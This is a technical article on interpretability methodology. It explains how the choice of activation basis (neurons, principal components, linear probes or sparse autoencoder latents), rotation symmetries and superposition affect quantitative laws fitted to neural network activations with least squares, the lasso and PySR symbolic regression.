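# Choosing the activation basis on which to fit quantitative laws

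## What is being fitted, and in which coordinates

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what those numbers represent and how the network uses them, sometimes try to describe them with a short formula fitted to measured values. Such a formula is a quantitative law about the network. For example, when a language model reads a prompt that contains a number such as 37, some quantity inside the model may grow in proportion to that number, or with its logarithm, or rise and fall with its last digit.

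Any such law must be written in some set of coordinates, and the list of numbers is a vector that can be written along many different sets of axes. For example, if one coordinate is n + sin n and its neighbour is n − sin n, then half their sum is n and half their difference is sin n. These two new coordinates contain the same information as the originals but have shorter formulas. We choose the axes before fitting, and that choice partly determines which laws we can find.

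### Activation vectors, neurons and features

An activation vector h is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word) when the network is a language model. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

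h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention, Attn, moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂ at each position separately. Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations as the network computes them, usually just after the nonlinearity. In the MLP above, it is one entry of σ(W₁h′ + b₁). Because σ acts on each entry separately, these axes are special to the network, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls them a privileged basis. The paper describes the residual stream as having no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect its axes to be more meaningful than other directions.

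"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the third and admit that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. The causal requirement matters for fitting because a direction can follow a neat formula even if the network doesn't use it, and only this definition excludes such directions. Most methods assume the simplest case, in which each feature has a single direction and its strength is the distance along that direction.

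### Four bases for one vector

Here, a basis is any set of directions used to express h, including sets with more than d members. This is looser than the definition in linear algebra, where a basis for vectors with d entries has exactly d independent directions.

In the neuron basis, the value is h_j, the j-th entry of the vector. The main advantage of this basis is that it requires no estimation.

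Principal component analysis takes the activation vectors from a dataset, subtracts their mean μ, and finds the unit direction p₁ along which they vary most. It then finds p₂, the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to p₁, and so on. The coordinate of an activation vector h on component k is p_k·(h − μ), where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The method needs no labels, but the components depend on which prompts are in the dataset.

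To train a linear probe, researchers label each input with the property of interest, then fit a direction w and an offset b so that the readout w·h + b predicts the label. They usually fit yes-or-no properties with logistic regression, which passes the readout through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and numerical properties with ordinary linear regression. Each probe gives one direction and does not describe the rest of h.

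A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rebuild h from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, takes the value

z_i = ReLU(w_i·h + b_i)

and a decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m, commonly with a constant vector added. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty λ(z₁ + … + z_m), which pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given input. The number of latents m is usually a multiple of d. Each latent therefore has two directions, w_i for reading and d_i for writing back, and they need not coincide. Newer variants replace the ReLU with another rule, such as keeping only the k largest values.

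A toy case makes the difference concrete. Let h = (3, 1).

- The first neuron has the value 3.
- A principal component along (1, 1)/√2, with the mean at zero, gives 2.83.
- A probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1 gives 4.
- An SAE latent with w = (−1, 1) and b = 0.5 gives ReLU(−1.5), which is 0.

Any law about "the activation" is a law about one of these numbers. The bases also differ in how much of h they keep. All the neurons or all the principal components determine h exactly, but the latents determine only ĥ, so a law in terms of latents does not cover whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

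The large dictionary is meant to address the possibility that a layer is in superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap. For example, three features in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. If they are arrows from one point, 120 degrees apart, a reading along one arrow picks up part of the other two.

That unwanted part is interference. If only one of the three features is active, at strength 1, the reading along each of the other two arrows is −½, which a ReLU can remove. If two are active at strength 1, the reading along each of their arrows is ½ instead of 1.

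Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can also happen in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

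### Three kinds of law

Researchers fit three sorts of relation to activations, and the basis enters each at a different place.

An input-to-activation law has the form z = f(x), where x is a quantity in the input, such as a number in the prompt, and z is an internal value. The choice of basis determines which internal value z is, but it does not change x.

In an activation-to-output law, y = g(z₁, …, z_k), the internal values are instead the variables of the formula, and y is an output, such as the score a model gives to one possible next word. The basis affects the right side by determining which variables are available, and therefore how many the formula needs.

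A layer-to-layer law has internal values on both sides, so it requires two choices of basis, which need not match. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) fitted such laws to the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They used 32 principal components of a block's input as variables and 8 principal components of its output as targets, with a separate formula for each target. They chose this asymmetry deliberately, because each extra variable slows the search for a formula more than each extra target does. Since each target has its own formula, rotating the output axes gives eight different functions to fit.

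Sometimes the architecture determines the variables, so there is no basis to choose. *Weights to Code* (2026) studies a Discrete Transformer in which each small MLP unit takes a few numbers and returns one. The paper fits a formula directly to a unit's recorded inputs and outputs. A formula for the whole model, from the numbers in the prompt to the number in the answer, also requires no choice of basis, because it contains no internal values.

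### How symbolic regression finds and picks a formula

The oldest way to fit any of these laws is least squares. The researcher fixes the form in advance, say a + bn + cn², and solves for the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Because the form is fixed, the result here is the best-fitting parabola even if the true relation is a sine wave.

The lasso loosens this a little by starting from a long list of candidate terms (n, n², log n, sin n and so on). It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the remaining terms make up the law. The law is still a weighted sum of terms from the list, so it cannot include a sine whose frequency was not listed.

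Symbolic regression searches over the formulas themselves. Most of the work here uses PySR, an open-source tool by Miles Cranmer, who also co-authored *SymTorch*. PySR stores each formula as an expression tree. For x₀² + cos x₃, the top node is a plus sign. One branch below it is a multiplication sign with two x₀ nodes below it, and the other is a cosine with x₃ below it. The formula's complexity is its number of nodes, in this case six. According to PySR's *Features and Options*, every operator, constant and occurrence of a variable counts as 1 unless the user sets other weights.

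PySR's search imitates evolution. As Tan and colleagues describe it, PySR keeps several populations of formulas and repeatedly draws a random few from one of them. It usually selects the fittest of these and alters a copy by changing, adding or deleting a node, or by swapping branches with another formula. Between rounds it simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants, and it occasionally moves formulas between populations.

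What comes out is a list of formulas, the best one found at each complexity. From this list one can read off the Pareto front, which *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines as the models for which no other model has both lower complexity and lower error. To pick a single formula, PySR gives each one a score, the drop in the logarithm of the loss per added node:

score_j = −ln(loss_j / loss_{j−1}) / (complexity_j − complexity_{j−1})

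The default loss is the mean squared error. A high score means that, at that point on the front, a little extra length improved accuracy a lot. The default rule in PySR's *API Reference* first discards every formula whose loss exceeds 1.5 times the lowest loss on the list, then selects the formula with the highest score among the rest.

An example in PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* shows the rule at work. The data are 100 points with five variables, and the true relation is y = 2.5382 cos x₃ + x₀² − 0.5, without noise. The search returned these formulas (rounded here):

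| Nodes | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.43 | 42.35 | 0 |
| 3 | x₀² | 3.44 | 1.256 |
| 5 | x₀² − 0.281 | 3.36 | 0.012 |
| 6 | x₀² + cos x₃ | 1.37 | 0.898 |
| 8 | x₀² + 2.457 cos x₃ | 0.246 | 0.857 |
| 10 | x₀² + 2.538 (cos x₃ − 0.197) | 0.000 | infinite |

The last row is the true law, rearranged, and PySR picks it. If the search had stopped at eight nodes, x₀² would have the highest score, but its loss is about 14 times that of the best formula on the list. The 1.5 filter would remove it and leave only the eight-node formula. Tan and colleagues give the score alone as the selection rule, so on a front like this one, their rule and PySR's would select different laws from the same search.

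The score is a convention with no guarantee behind it, and *Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022), which uses the same formula, calls it a heuristic. It can also favour formulas that are too long. When Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to multiplication problems with three-digit numbers, the correct product x₀x₁ was on the front, but the selected formula was x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)). They read the extra term as a sign of systematic error in the model. They may be right, but the term is sizeable only where its denominator is close to zero, so it could equally be fitting a handful of wrong answers. Readers can judge this only if the whole front is printed, not just the selected row.

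Complexity also depends on the search settings. PySR's default operators are plus, minus, times and divide, and a search limited to them cannot return a sine, even if the data are periodic. *SymTorch* adds sine and the exponential function and counts each as three nodes. The claim that a law is shorter in one basis than in another is therefore meaningful only if both searches used the same operators, complexity weights and size limit.

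### The order of work

Fitting a law starts with choosing a layer, a token position and a set of inputs. The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of layer, because the inputs set the range over which we can claim the law holds, and principal components and probes both depend on them. The next step is to choose a basis, or two bases for a layer-to-layer law. Most problems start with this choice. Tan and colleagues observe that symbolic regression on raw measurements assumes that short equations exist in the measured coordinates, and that this assumption often fails. In poor coordinates, a search may find no compact formula, or it may find a long one that fits the data but reflects no simple underlying structure.

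The next step is to fit the law, using least squares if its form is already known from theory, the lasso if theory gives only a list of plausible terms, and symbolic regression if theory gives neither and there are few variables. The last step is to test the formula on held-out inputs and compare it with fits in other bases, since a formula can be short because of the choice of axes rather than the network.

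## How rotation and superposition change a fitted law

Rotating the axes can make a short law long, but the law stays exact, and rotating back makes it short again. Superposition is a more serious problem because interference can make the fitted coefficients wrong even when the form of the law is right.

### What survives a rotation

Let x = (x₁, …, x_d) be the activations in a basis where some law is short, and let u = Qx be the same activations after a rotation. The rows of the matrix Q are d unit vectors at right angles to each other, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix. For any two vectors a and b, it follows that

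(Qa)·(Qb) = a·(QᵀQb) = a·b

A rotation Q preserves lengths and angles because they depend only on dot products, which Q leaves unchanged. It also preserves the rank of a set of activations, meaning the number of independent directions they occupy, because multiplying by Qᵀ undoes the rotation.

The same identity applies to least squares. A linear prediction w·x equals (Qw)·u, so both bases allow the same predictions. The best prediction and its R², the share of the variance of y that the fit explains, are therefore the same in both, provided the fit uses all d coordinates. This also holds for stretched axes, since the weights can compensate for any invertible change of coordinates. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ(w₁² + … + w_d²) to the squared error. Rotation leaves the ridge fit unchanged because Qw has the same length as w, but stretching generally changes it.

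Likewise, any polynomial in x is a polynomial of the same degree in u, so changing the basis changes neither the degree of a polynomial law nor the R² of a fit that includes all the squares and products.

Anything counted axis by axis changes. Take y = x₁² and rotate the first two axes by 45°, so that u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Then x₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and

y = x₁² = ½u₁² + u₁u₂ + ½u₂²

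The rotation turns the single term x₁·x₁ into three terms. PySR counts 3 nodes in the original and 15 in the expanded form, though a search could also find the factored form 0.5(u₁ + u₂)(u₁ + u₂), which has 9.

If x₁ is a weighted sum of d rotated coordinates, its square contains d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products, or d(d + 1)/2 terms. With ten axes, that is 55 terms. Factoring helps less than it did with two axes. A sum of ten variables, each with its own coefficient, takes 39 nodes, and without a squaring operator the formula must contain that sum twice, for a total of 79 nodes. Many searches set a size limit below that.

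The lasso has the same problem because its penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. A weight of 1 on one axis contributes 1 to the penalty. After a rotation that spreads it evenly over d axes, each weight is 1/√d and the sum is √d, or 3.16 for ten axes. At the same penalty strength, the lasso therefore shrinks the rotated law more and may drop some of its terms.

When a law is fitted to predict the activation instead of taking it as input, the extra length is in the expression for the activation, as in the earlier example of n + sin n and n − sin n.

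### How little one axis can show

Researchers often look for a law by plotting one coordinate at a time against a quantity of interest. If the law depended equally on d axes, how much of it would each plot show?

Suppose that u₁, …, u_d are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let s = (u₁ + … + u_d)/√d, which also has variance 1. For the linear law y = s, the average of y at a given value of u₁ is u₁/√d, which has variance 1/d. No function of u₁ predicts y with a smaller mean squared error than this average, so no formula in u₁ explains more than 1/d of the variance of y.

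For the quadratic law y = s², the average of y at a given u₁ is (u₁² + d − 1)/d. The square of a standard Gaussian has variance 2, so this average has variance 2/d² and y has variance 2. The best single axis therefore explains 1/d² of the variance in y.

| Axes | Terms in the expanded square | Best axis, linear law | Best axis, quadratic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 55 | 10% | 1% |
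| 100 | 5,050 | 1% | 0.01% |

Fitting a separate curve to each axis and adding them up helps only a little. The d squares together explain 1/d of the quadratic law, and the rest comes from products of different coordinates. With ten axes, the summed curves would miss 90% of the law, even though the law is exact.

Few real laws are spread this evenly across axes. If the largest weight on any axis is a, the best axis explains a fraction a² of a linear law and a⁴ of a quadratic one. With a = 0.9, these are 81% and 66%, so a slightly misaligned axis still captures most of the law.

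### Fitting methods that depend on the axes

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, distinguished fitting methods that depend on the axes from those that do not. He calls a learning method rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to the training inputs and the test input never changes the prediction. Logistic regression with a squared (L2) penalty has this property. For a rotation M and weights θ, the readout θ·x equals (Mθ)·(Mx), and the penalty θ·θ equals (Mθ)·(Mθ). Training on rotated data therefore gives rotated weights and the same predictions.

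Ng's list of rotation-invariant methods includes the perceptron, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from a symmetric random start. It also includes any method that first converts the data to principal components, provided the inputs were not rescaled to equal variance beforehand. Logistic regression with a penalty on absolute values (L1) is not invariant, and neither are decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time. Symbolic regression is not invariant either, because its formulas refer to individual coordinates, unless it runs on principal components. These rotate with the data, so the search receives the same inputs whatever the basis of the raw activations, apart from the arbitrary sign of each component.

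Ng then shows that when only a few of n inputs matter, the number of training examples needed with the L1 penalty grows with the logarithm of n. He also proves that for every rotationally invariant method, there is a simple problem, in which the label is 1 whenever x₁ exceeds a threshold, that requires a number of examples at least proportional to n. In his simulations with one relevant input and 100 training examples, the L1 fit stayed accurate as the number of inputs rose to 1,000, while the error of the L2 fit approached 50%, the same as random guessing.

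The lower bound is a worst case, and results of this type lose their force once there are more examples than dimensions. Without noise, least squares then finds the relevant input exactly. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, show that the gap returns when the labels are noisy. Their label is one input plus noise of variance σ², and the training set has m times as many examples as dimensions. Any rotationally invariant method then has an expected error of at least

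((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m)

above the noise. With σ² = 1 and m = 4, this is about 20% of the variance of the signal when d is large.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to logistic regression on yes-or-no labels, the usual way to train a linear probe. With n examples and s relevant coordinates out of d, the excess loss of an invariant method is at least of order (d − 1)/n, while a simple non-invariant method achieves order (s log d)/n. For d = 2,000 and s = 1, the numerators are 1,999 and about 7.6, although unknown constants multiply both. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs of equal variance in every direction, which activations rarely resemble.

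These theorems support using sparse methods only when the relevant quantity lies along or close to one of the axes. After a rotation that spreads it over all d axes, s equals d, and the guarantee s log d/n is no better than an invariant method's. Fitting a lasso or a symbolic formula to raw activations therefore assumes that the basis is right, and the sparse method has little advantage if it is wrong.

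### Why the network's function does not fix the axes

The outputs of a transformer cannot settle which axes of the residual stream are right. Consider an MLP block that adds W₂σ(W₁h) to the residual stream h. Replace h by Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. If W₁ becomes W₁A⁻¹ and W₂ becomes AW₂, the block now adds

AW₂σ(W₁A⁻¹Ah) = AW₂σ(W₁h)

which is the old contribution in the new coordinates. The input to σ has not changed at all. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes in reviewing an argument by Ashkboos and colleagues, the rotation therefore does not have to commute with the nonlinearity. The same substitution works for attention, where the query, key and value matrices read from the stream and an output matrix writes back to it.

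Most current models apply RMSNorm before each block reads the residual stream, dividing h by the root mean square of its entries. Rotations and reflections preserve that number but stretching does not, so normalisation restricts A to rotations and reflections. *ARO* (2026) states the resulting symmetry for the whole model: applying the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the transformer's function unchanged.

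Two models can give identical answers to every prompt even if coordinate 17 of the residual stream is n in one and (n + sin n)/√2 in the other. The short formula for coordinate 17 in the first model describes how that model stores its numbers. Anything we can learn from it about what the model computes is equally true of the second model.

After dividing, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which limits how the basis can change without affecting the model's output. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains are kept separate from the weight matrices, and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, the only changes allowed are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix allows any rotation again and doesn't itself change any output. The older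 LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the algebra for moving that subtraction into neighbouring matrices, after which rotations again leave the output unchanged.

Queries and keys can also be rotated together inside each attention head without changing any score, because the head compares them through dot products. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves this step by step for its attention blocks. A law fitted to individual query coordinates is therefore no better justified than one fitted to individual coordinates of the residual stream.

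The freedom ends at an elementwise nonlinearity. Take the vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1). ReLU turns both into (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45° as above before applying ReLU, the results are (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). No matrix placed after the ReLU can undo the rotation, because it would have to turn (1, 0) into two different vectors. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which matrices applied before a nonlinearity can be undone by a matrix after it. For ReLU, these are only the matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

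| Activations | Changes of axes that can leave every output the same |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, gains multiplied into the weights | any rotation or reflection |
| Residual stream, separate RMSNorm gains | reordering, separate sign flips |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm left in place | reordering, one sign flip for all axes |
| MLP neurons after ReLU | reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron |

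A law fitted to a ReLU neuron has a definite form, but its scale is arbitrary. If we double the neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, a fitted law of 3 log n becomes 6 log n, while the network's output stays the same.

All of this applies to trained networks, but training itself may favour some axes of the residual stream over others. The common optimiser Adam scales each weight's step separately, so its updates depend on how the network is rotated.

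### The Lorenz equations in learned coordinates

Tan and colleagues ran an experiment in which the true law is known and the coordinates are not. The Lorenz system describes a point that moves through three-dimensional space on a chaotic path with two lobes:

- ż_x = σ(z_y − z_x)
- ż_y = z_x(ρ − z_z) − z_y
- ż_z = z_x z_y − βz_z

The dots denote rates of change, and the constants were σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 2.7. Multiplied out, the three right-hand sides have seven terms in total.

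The experimenters simulated one path of 160,000 steps and used half of it for training. They converted each three-number state into ten numbers with a fixed random linear map and trained a model to predict the rates of change of the ten. A linear encoder reduced the ten numbers to three, a small MLP computed the rates of change of the three, and a decoder converted the result back to ten. They then ran PySR on the MLP, allowing only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and at most 35 nodes per equation.

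The search returned three long equations. The first was

(−0.14x₂ + 11.59)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48

where x₀, x₁ and x₂ are the learned coordinates. Multiplied out, the three equations have 9, 7 and 10 terms, so the seven terms have become 26. They nevertheless predict well. On the held-out half of the path, their mean squared error was 15.65 against a variance of 8,631, or about 0.2%. The MLP did better there, with 8.18, but over 200 new paths from random starting points the equations had the lower error. Tan and colleagues mapped the path traced by the equations back through the linear maps and recovered the two lobes.

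The paper gives two reasons why the equations differ from Lorenz's: the learned coordinates are arbitrary, and the MLP was imperfect. The degree of the terms helps to separate these causes. A linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, turns a quadratic system into another quadratic system with up to ten terms per equation, which could explain nearly all of the extra terms. It cannot produce cubic terms, so the three cubic terms among the 26, including x₁x₂², must come from errors in the MLP or in the search.

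The training loss included what the paper calls a sparsity term, but this term did not favour any set of axes over a rotated one. It penalised the sum of the squared coordinates and of their squared rates of change, and rotation changes neither sum. The encoder and the outer layers of the MLP can absorb the rotation, so any rotation of the learned coordinates would have had the same loss. Methods that learn the basis together with the law replace this kind of penalty with one that depends on the axes.

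Mixing is less harmful when the mixed quantities share a form. In another of their experiments, a network predicted the motion of particles joined by springs. One part of it computed a two-number message for each pair of particles, and another part added the messages and predicted the acceleration. Forces also add, so the second part has to be linear in the messages, and each message must then be an invertible linear mixture of the two components of the force. One fitted message was

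(1/r − 0.9995)(0.886Δy + 1.856Δx) + 0.032

with r the distance between the particles and Δx and Δy its components. Both components of a spring force contain the same factor in r, so the mixture leaves that factor intact and the law is easy to recognise. The three Lorenz equations have different forms, and there the mixture hides all of them.

### Superposition shrinks the slope

A rotation keeps as many coordinates as there were before. Suppose instead that a layer with d dimensions represents m features, each along its own unit direction w_j:

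h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_m w_m

Here x_j is the strength of feature j. Reading along w_i gives

readout = w_i·h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i}(w_i·w_j)x_j

since w_i·w_i = 1. The sum is the interference, and each product w_i·w_j is the overlap between two directions.

Now suppose that an output y is exactly equal to x_i. The researcher can measure only the readout r = x_i + e, where e is the interference, and fits a line for y against r. The least-squares slope is the covariance of y and r divided by the variance of r. If the features are independent, that comes to

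slope = Var(x_i)/(Var(x_i) + Var(e))

and if they also have equal variance, to 1/(1 + Σ_{j≠i}(w_i·w_j)²). With 200 other features, each overlapping by 0.05, the sum is 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5 and the slope is 1/1.5 = 0.67 instead of 1. An overlap of 0.05 looks negligible, and yet 200 of them remove a third of the coefficient. More data does not help, because the formula contains no sample size.

Under these assumptions, the error in the fitted slope depends on whether the readout r is the target or the predictor. In an input-to-activation law, r is the target and x_i the predictor, so independent interference acts as ordinary noise in the target and the slope stays at its correct value of 1. In an activation-to-output law, r is the predictor and the slope is a third too small. R² is 0.67 in both cases.

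In d dimensions, the squared overlap of two random unit vectors averages 1/d, so an overlap of 0.05 is typical in 400 dimensions. With m random feature directions, the fitted slope is about 1/(1 + m/d), which is about 0.2 when there are four times as many features as dimensions.

A fitted linear readout does better than a reading along w_i, because it can tilt away from the features that interfere most. But a vector of d numbers holds at most d independent linear combinations of the m features, so if the features are independent and have equal variance, even the best linear readouts have an average R² over all features of at most d/m. With twice as many features as dimensions, that limit is 50%, compared with about 33% for readings along w_i when the feature directions are random.

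Real features may be absent on most inputs, but this changes the slope only if the fit uses that sparsity, for example by keeping only the inputs on which x_i is active. If each of the 201 features is active on 1% of inputs, with active values of mean 0 and variance 1, then over all inputs x_i has variance 0.01 and the interference has variance 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the slope is still 0.67. On the inputs where x_i is active, x_i has variance 1 while the interference still has variance 0.005, so the slope is 1/1.005, or about 0.995. If the active values were instead positive and exponentially distributed, this slope would be about 0.99.

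Inputs must be selected by something other than the readout, such as a known property of the prompt, because keeping those with large readouts favours inputs on which the interference happened to be positive. Sparse autoencoders select by a threshold on a readout and have their own biases, which a later section covers.

Sparse features can also make a straight law look curved. In this example the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A readout of 0.05 is nearly always interference, so x_i averages close to 0 there, while a readout of 1 nearly always comes from x_i, which then averages close to 1. The relation fitted over all inputs is therefore flat near zero and steeper further out, and a symbolic search could return a threshold that the network does not have.

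### Cross terms in a quadratic law

For a quadratic law, interference adds terms as well as shrinking coefficients. Suppose that a later layer squares the readout. Then

r² = x_i² + 2Σ_j(w_i·w_j)x_i x_j + (Σ_j(w_i·w_j)x_j)²

where the sums run over the other features. With 200 of them at an overlap of 0.05, the single term x_i² comes with 200 products of the form 0.1x_i x_j and 20,100 smaller terms from the last bracket. Each is small. For independent Gaussian features of variance 1, however, the variance of r² is 4.5 and x_i² accounts for 2 of it, or 44%. This is the square of the 0.67 for a linear law, the same pattern that gave 1/d and 1/d² for a rotation.

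Conversely, suppose the output is exactly x_i² and the researcher fits it with the readout r. The best prediction from r is 0.44r² + 0.33. A search with enough data would return the right form, but with less than half the right coefficient and a constant that corresponds to nothing in the network. The fit's R² would be 0.44, and a more complicated formula in r would not improve it. Explaining any of the remaining 56% of the variance would require more readouts, because the missing information is in other features.

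### When the underlying variables can be recovered

So far we have assumed that features have directions and calculated how they affect a fit. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study when training leads a network to represent the variables behind its data in a recoverable way at all. They call these latent variables, but we call them underlying variables to avoid confusion with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

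In the model, n underlying variables z determine the input through a fixed, continuous, invertible function. A softmax turns the linear scores W*z into label probabilities. The rank of W*, written n′, is the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the label probabilities. A network with m neurons computes h from the input, then applies a linear readout U and a softmax. All four theorems assume that training reaches the global minimum of the loss with unlimited data.

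**Enough neurons: a linear mixture.** If m is at least n′, every optimal network satisfies

h = Az + ν(z), with UA = W*

so the neurons contain a linear mixture of the variables plus a part ν that the readout ignores. The proof compares two labels. The logarithm of the ratio of their true probabilities is linear in z, and the network's version of it is linear in h. At the optimum the two must agree for every pair of labels, which forces the part of h that the readout uses to be linear in z. The theorem does not determine A, so this is the situation of the Lorenz experiment: a short law exists in some linear coordinates, and the neurons need not be those coordinates. The unused part ν can be any function of z, and a formula fitted to a neuron may be describing that.

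Each neuron matches one variable, up to order and a positive scale factor, under a much longer list of conditions. The number of neurons must equal both n and n′. The variables must be non-negative, and within each class they must be independent and exponentially distributed. All classes must be equally common and have the same entropy. The activations must also be non-negative, with a fixed average variance within classes. Training must select the optimal network with the smallest mean squared activation.

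That last condition rules out mixtures. If a neuron combines two positive variables, its mean square contains a positive cross term, so only a network with one variable per neuron has no cross terms.

Zhou and Klindt tested this with five variables, 100 classes and ten runs per condition. They scored each run by the average correlation between each variable and its best-matching neuron. Nearly every run recovered the variables up to a linear map, but getting one neuron to represent each variable was much harder. With a ReLU output and no weight decay, only 3 of 10 runs reached a score of 0.90 within a million updates. All ten did with a weight decay of 0.03, which pulls all weights towards zero.

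They then broke the conditions one at a time, starting from a score of 0.994. Flipping the sign of 10% of the variables' values lowered the score to 0.770, and flipping half of them lowered it to 0.049. Many quantities that researchers look for in a network take both signs, so they don't meet this condition. Replacing the ReLU with a linear output lowered the score only to 0.968. This is surprising because, with a linear output, rotating the neurons changes neither the loss nor the size of the weights. The most likely remaining explanation is that the optimiser, a version of Adam, singled out the axes.

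Nobody knows the true variables in real networks, so Zhou and Klindt used an indirect test. If interpretable neurons correspond to real variables, they should have close counterparts in other networks. The correlation between a neuron's interpretability score and its similarity to its best match in another network was positive for all 12 ordered pairs of four vision models and weaker for three small language models. For neurons in two macaques, it was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31). The results fit the theorem, but common, simple features could also be both easier to interpret and more likely to recur for reasons unrelated to it.

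The variables can outnumber the neurons if the labels depend only on n′ mixtures of the variables, A*z, and the network has at least n′ neurons. Sparse recovery can then identify every variable if at most k variables are nonzero at once and A* does not map any nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero. Two different candidates for z, each with at most k nonzero entries, differ in at most 2k places, so the second condition ensures that they produce different activations.

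In the test, 16 variables passed through 8 mixtures into 8 neurons, with one to three variables active at a time. An ordinary linear readout levelled off at an R² of about 0.5, the ceiling d/m derived above. A lasso given the mixing matrix recovered the variables almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which also had to find the matrix, scored about 0.86 with one active variable and clearly lower with two or three. Zhou and Klindt present the theorem as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders work. The theorem guarantees that a sparse solution is unique once the dictionary is known, but a sparse autoencoder also has to find the dictionary.

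If the number of neurons m is smaller than n′, the optimal network is in general nonlinear in the variables. In the test, which used n′ = 8 and between 2 and 10 neurons, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one whenever there were fewer than 8 neurons. With 8 or more, both came close to zero error. Linear readouts of a nonlinear network can be curved functions of the variables, so a symbolic search may return a formula for the distortion introduced by the encoding.

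This theorem requires the variables to have a positive, continuous density over some open region, which excludes variables that are exactly zero on most inputs. The sparse-recovery theorem allows such variables but requires enough neurons for every mixture that the labels depend on. Neither theorem covers the case where a network has too few neurons for its task and its features are usually absent. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in their toy models under these conditions.

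## Fitting on individual neurons

Individual neurons are most likely to follow a short law just after an elementwise nonlinearity, where the network fixes the axes up to order and scale. They are even more likely to do so in a small network trained on one task, because it has few quantities to represent and may have many neurons for each.

Many current language models, including Llama, use gated MLPs. Each neuron's value is then the product of two readouts, and one of them first passes through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

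z_i = SiLU(g_i·h) × (u_i·h)

These axes are fixed too, but negating both u_i and the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The sign of a law fitted to such a neuron is therefore arbitrary, as is its scale.

### Residual-stream coordinates and the Adam optimiser

Residual-stream coordinates are weaker candidates because rotating the stream need not change the output. If training also treated all directions alike, a feature of strength 1 would contribute only about 1/√d to each of the d coordinates.

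In practice, some coordinates produce unusually large values. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter language model and counted any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced outliers. They also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for Gaussian values and higher for values with heavy tails. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of one activation vector should look Gaussian. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

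The experimenters then tested possible causes of the heavy tails. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not need its original axes for numerical precision. When they trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers, the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute, while the stream had a kurtosis of about 3.

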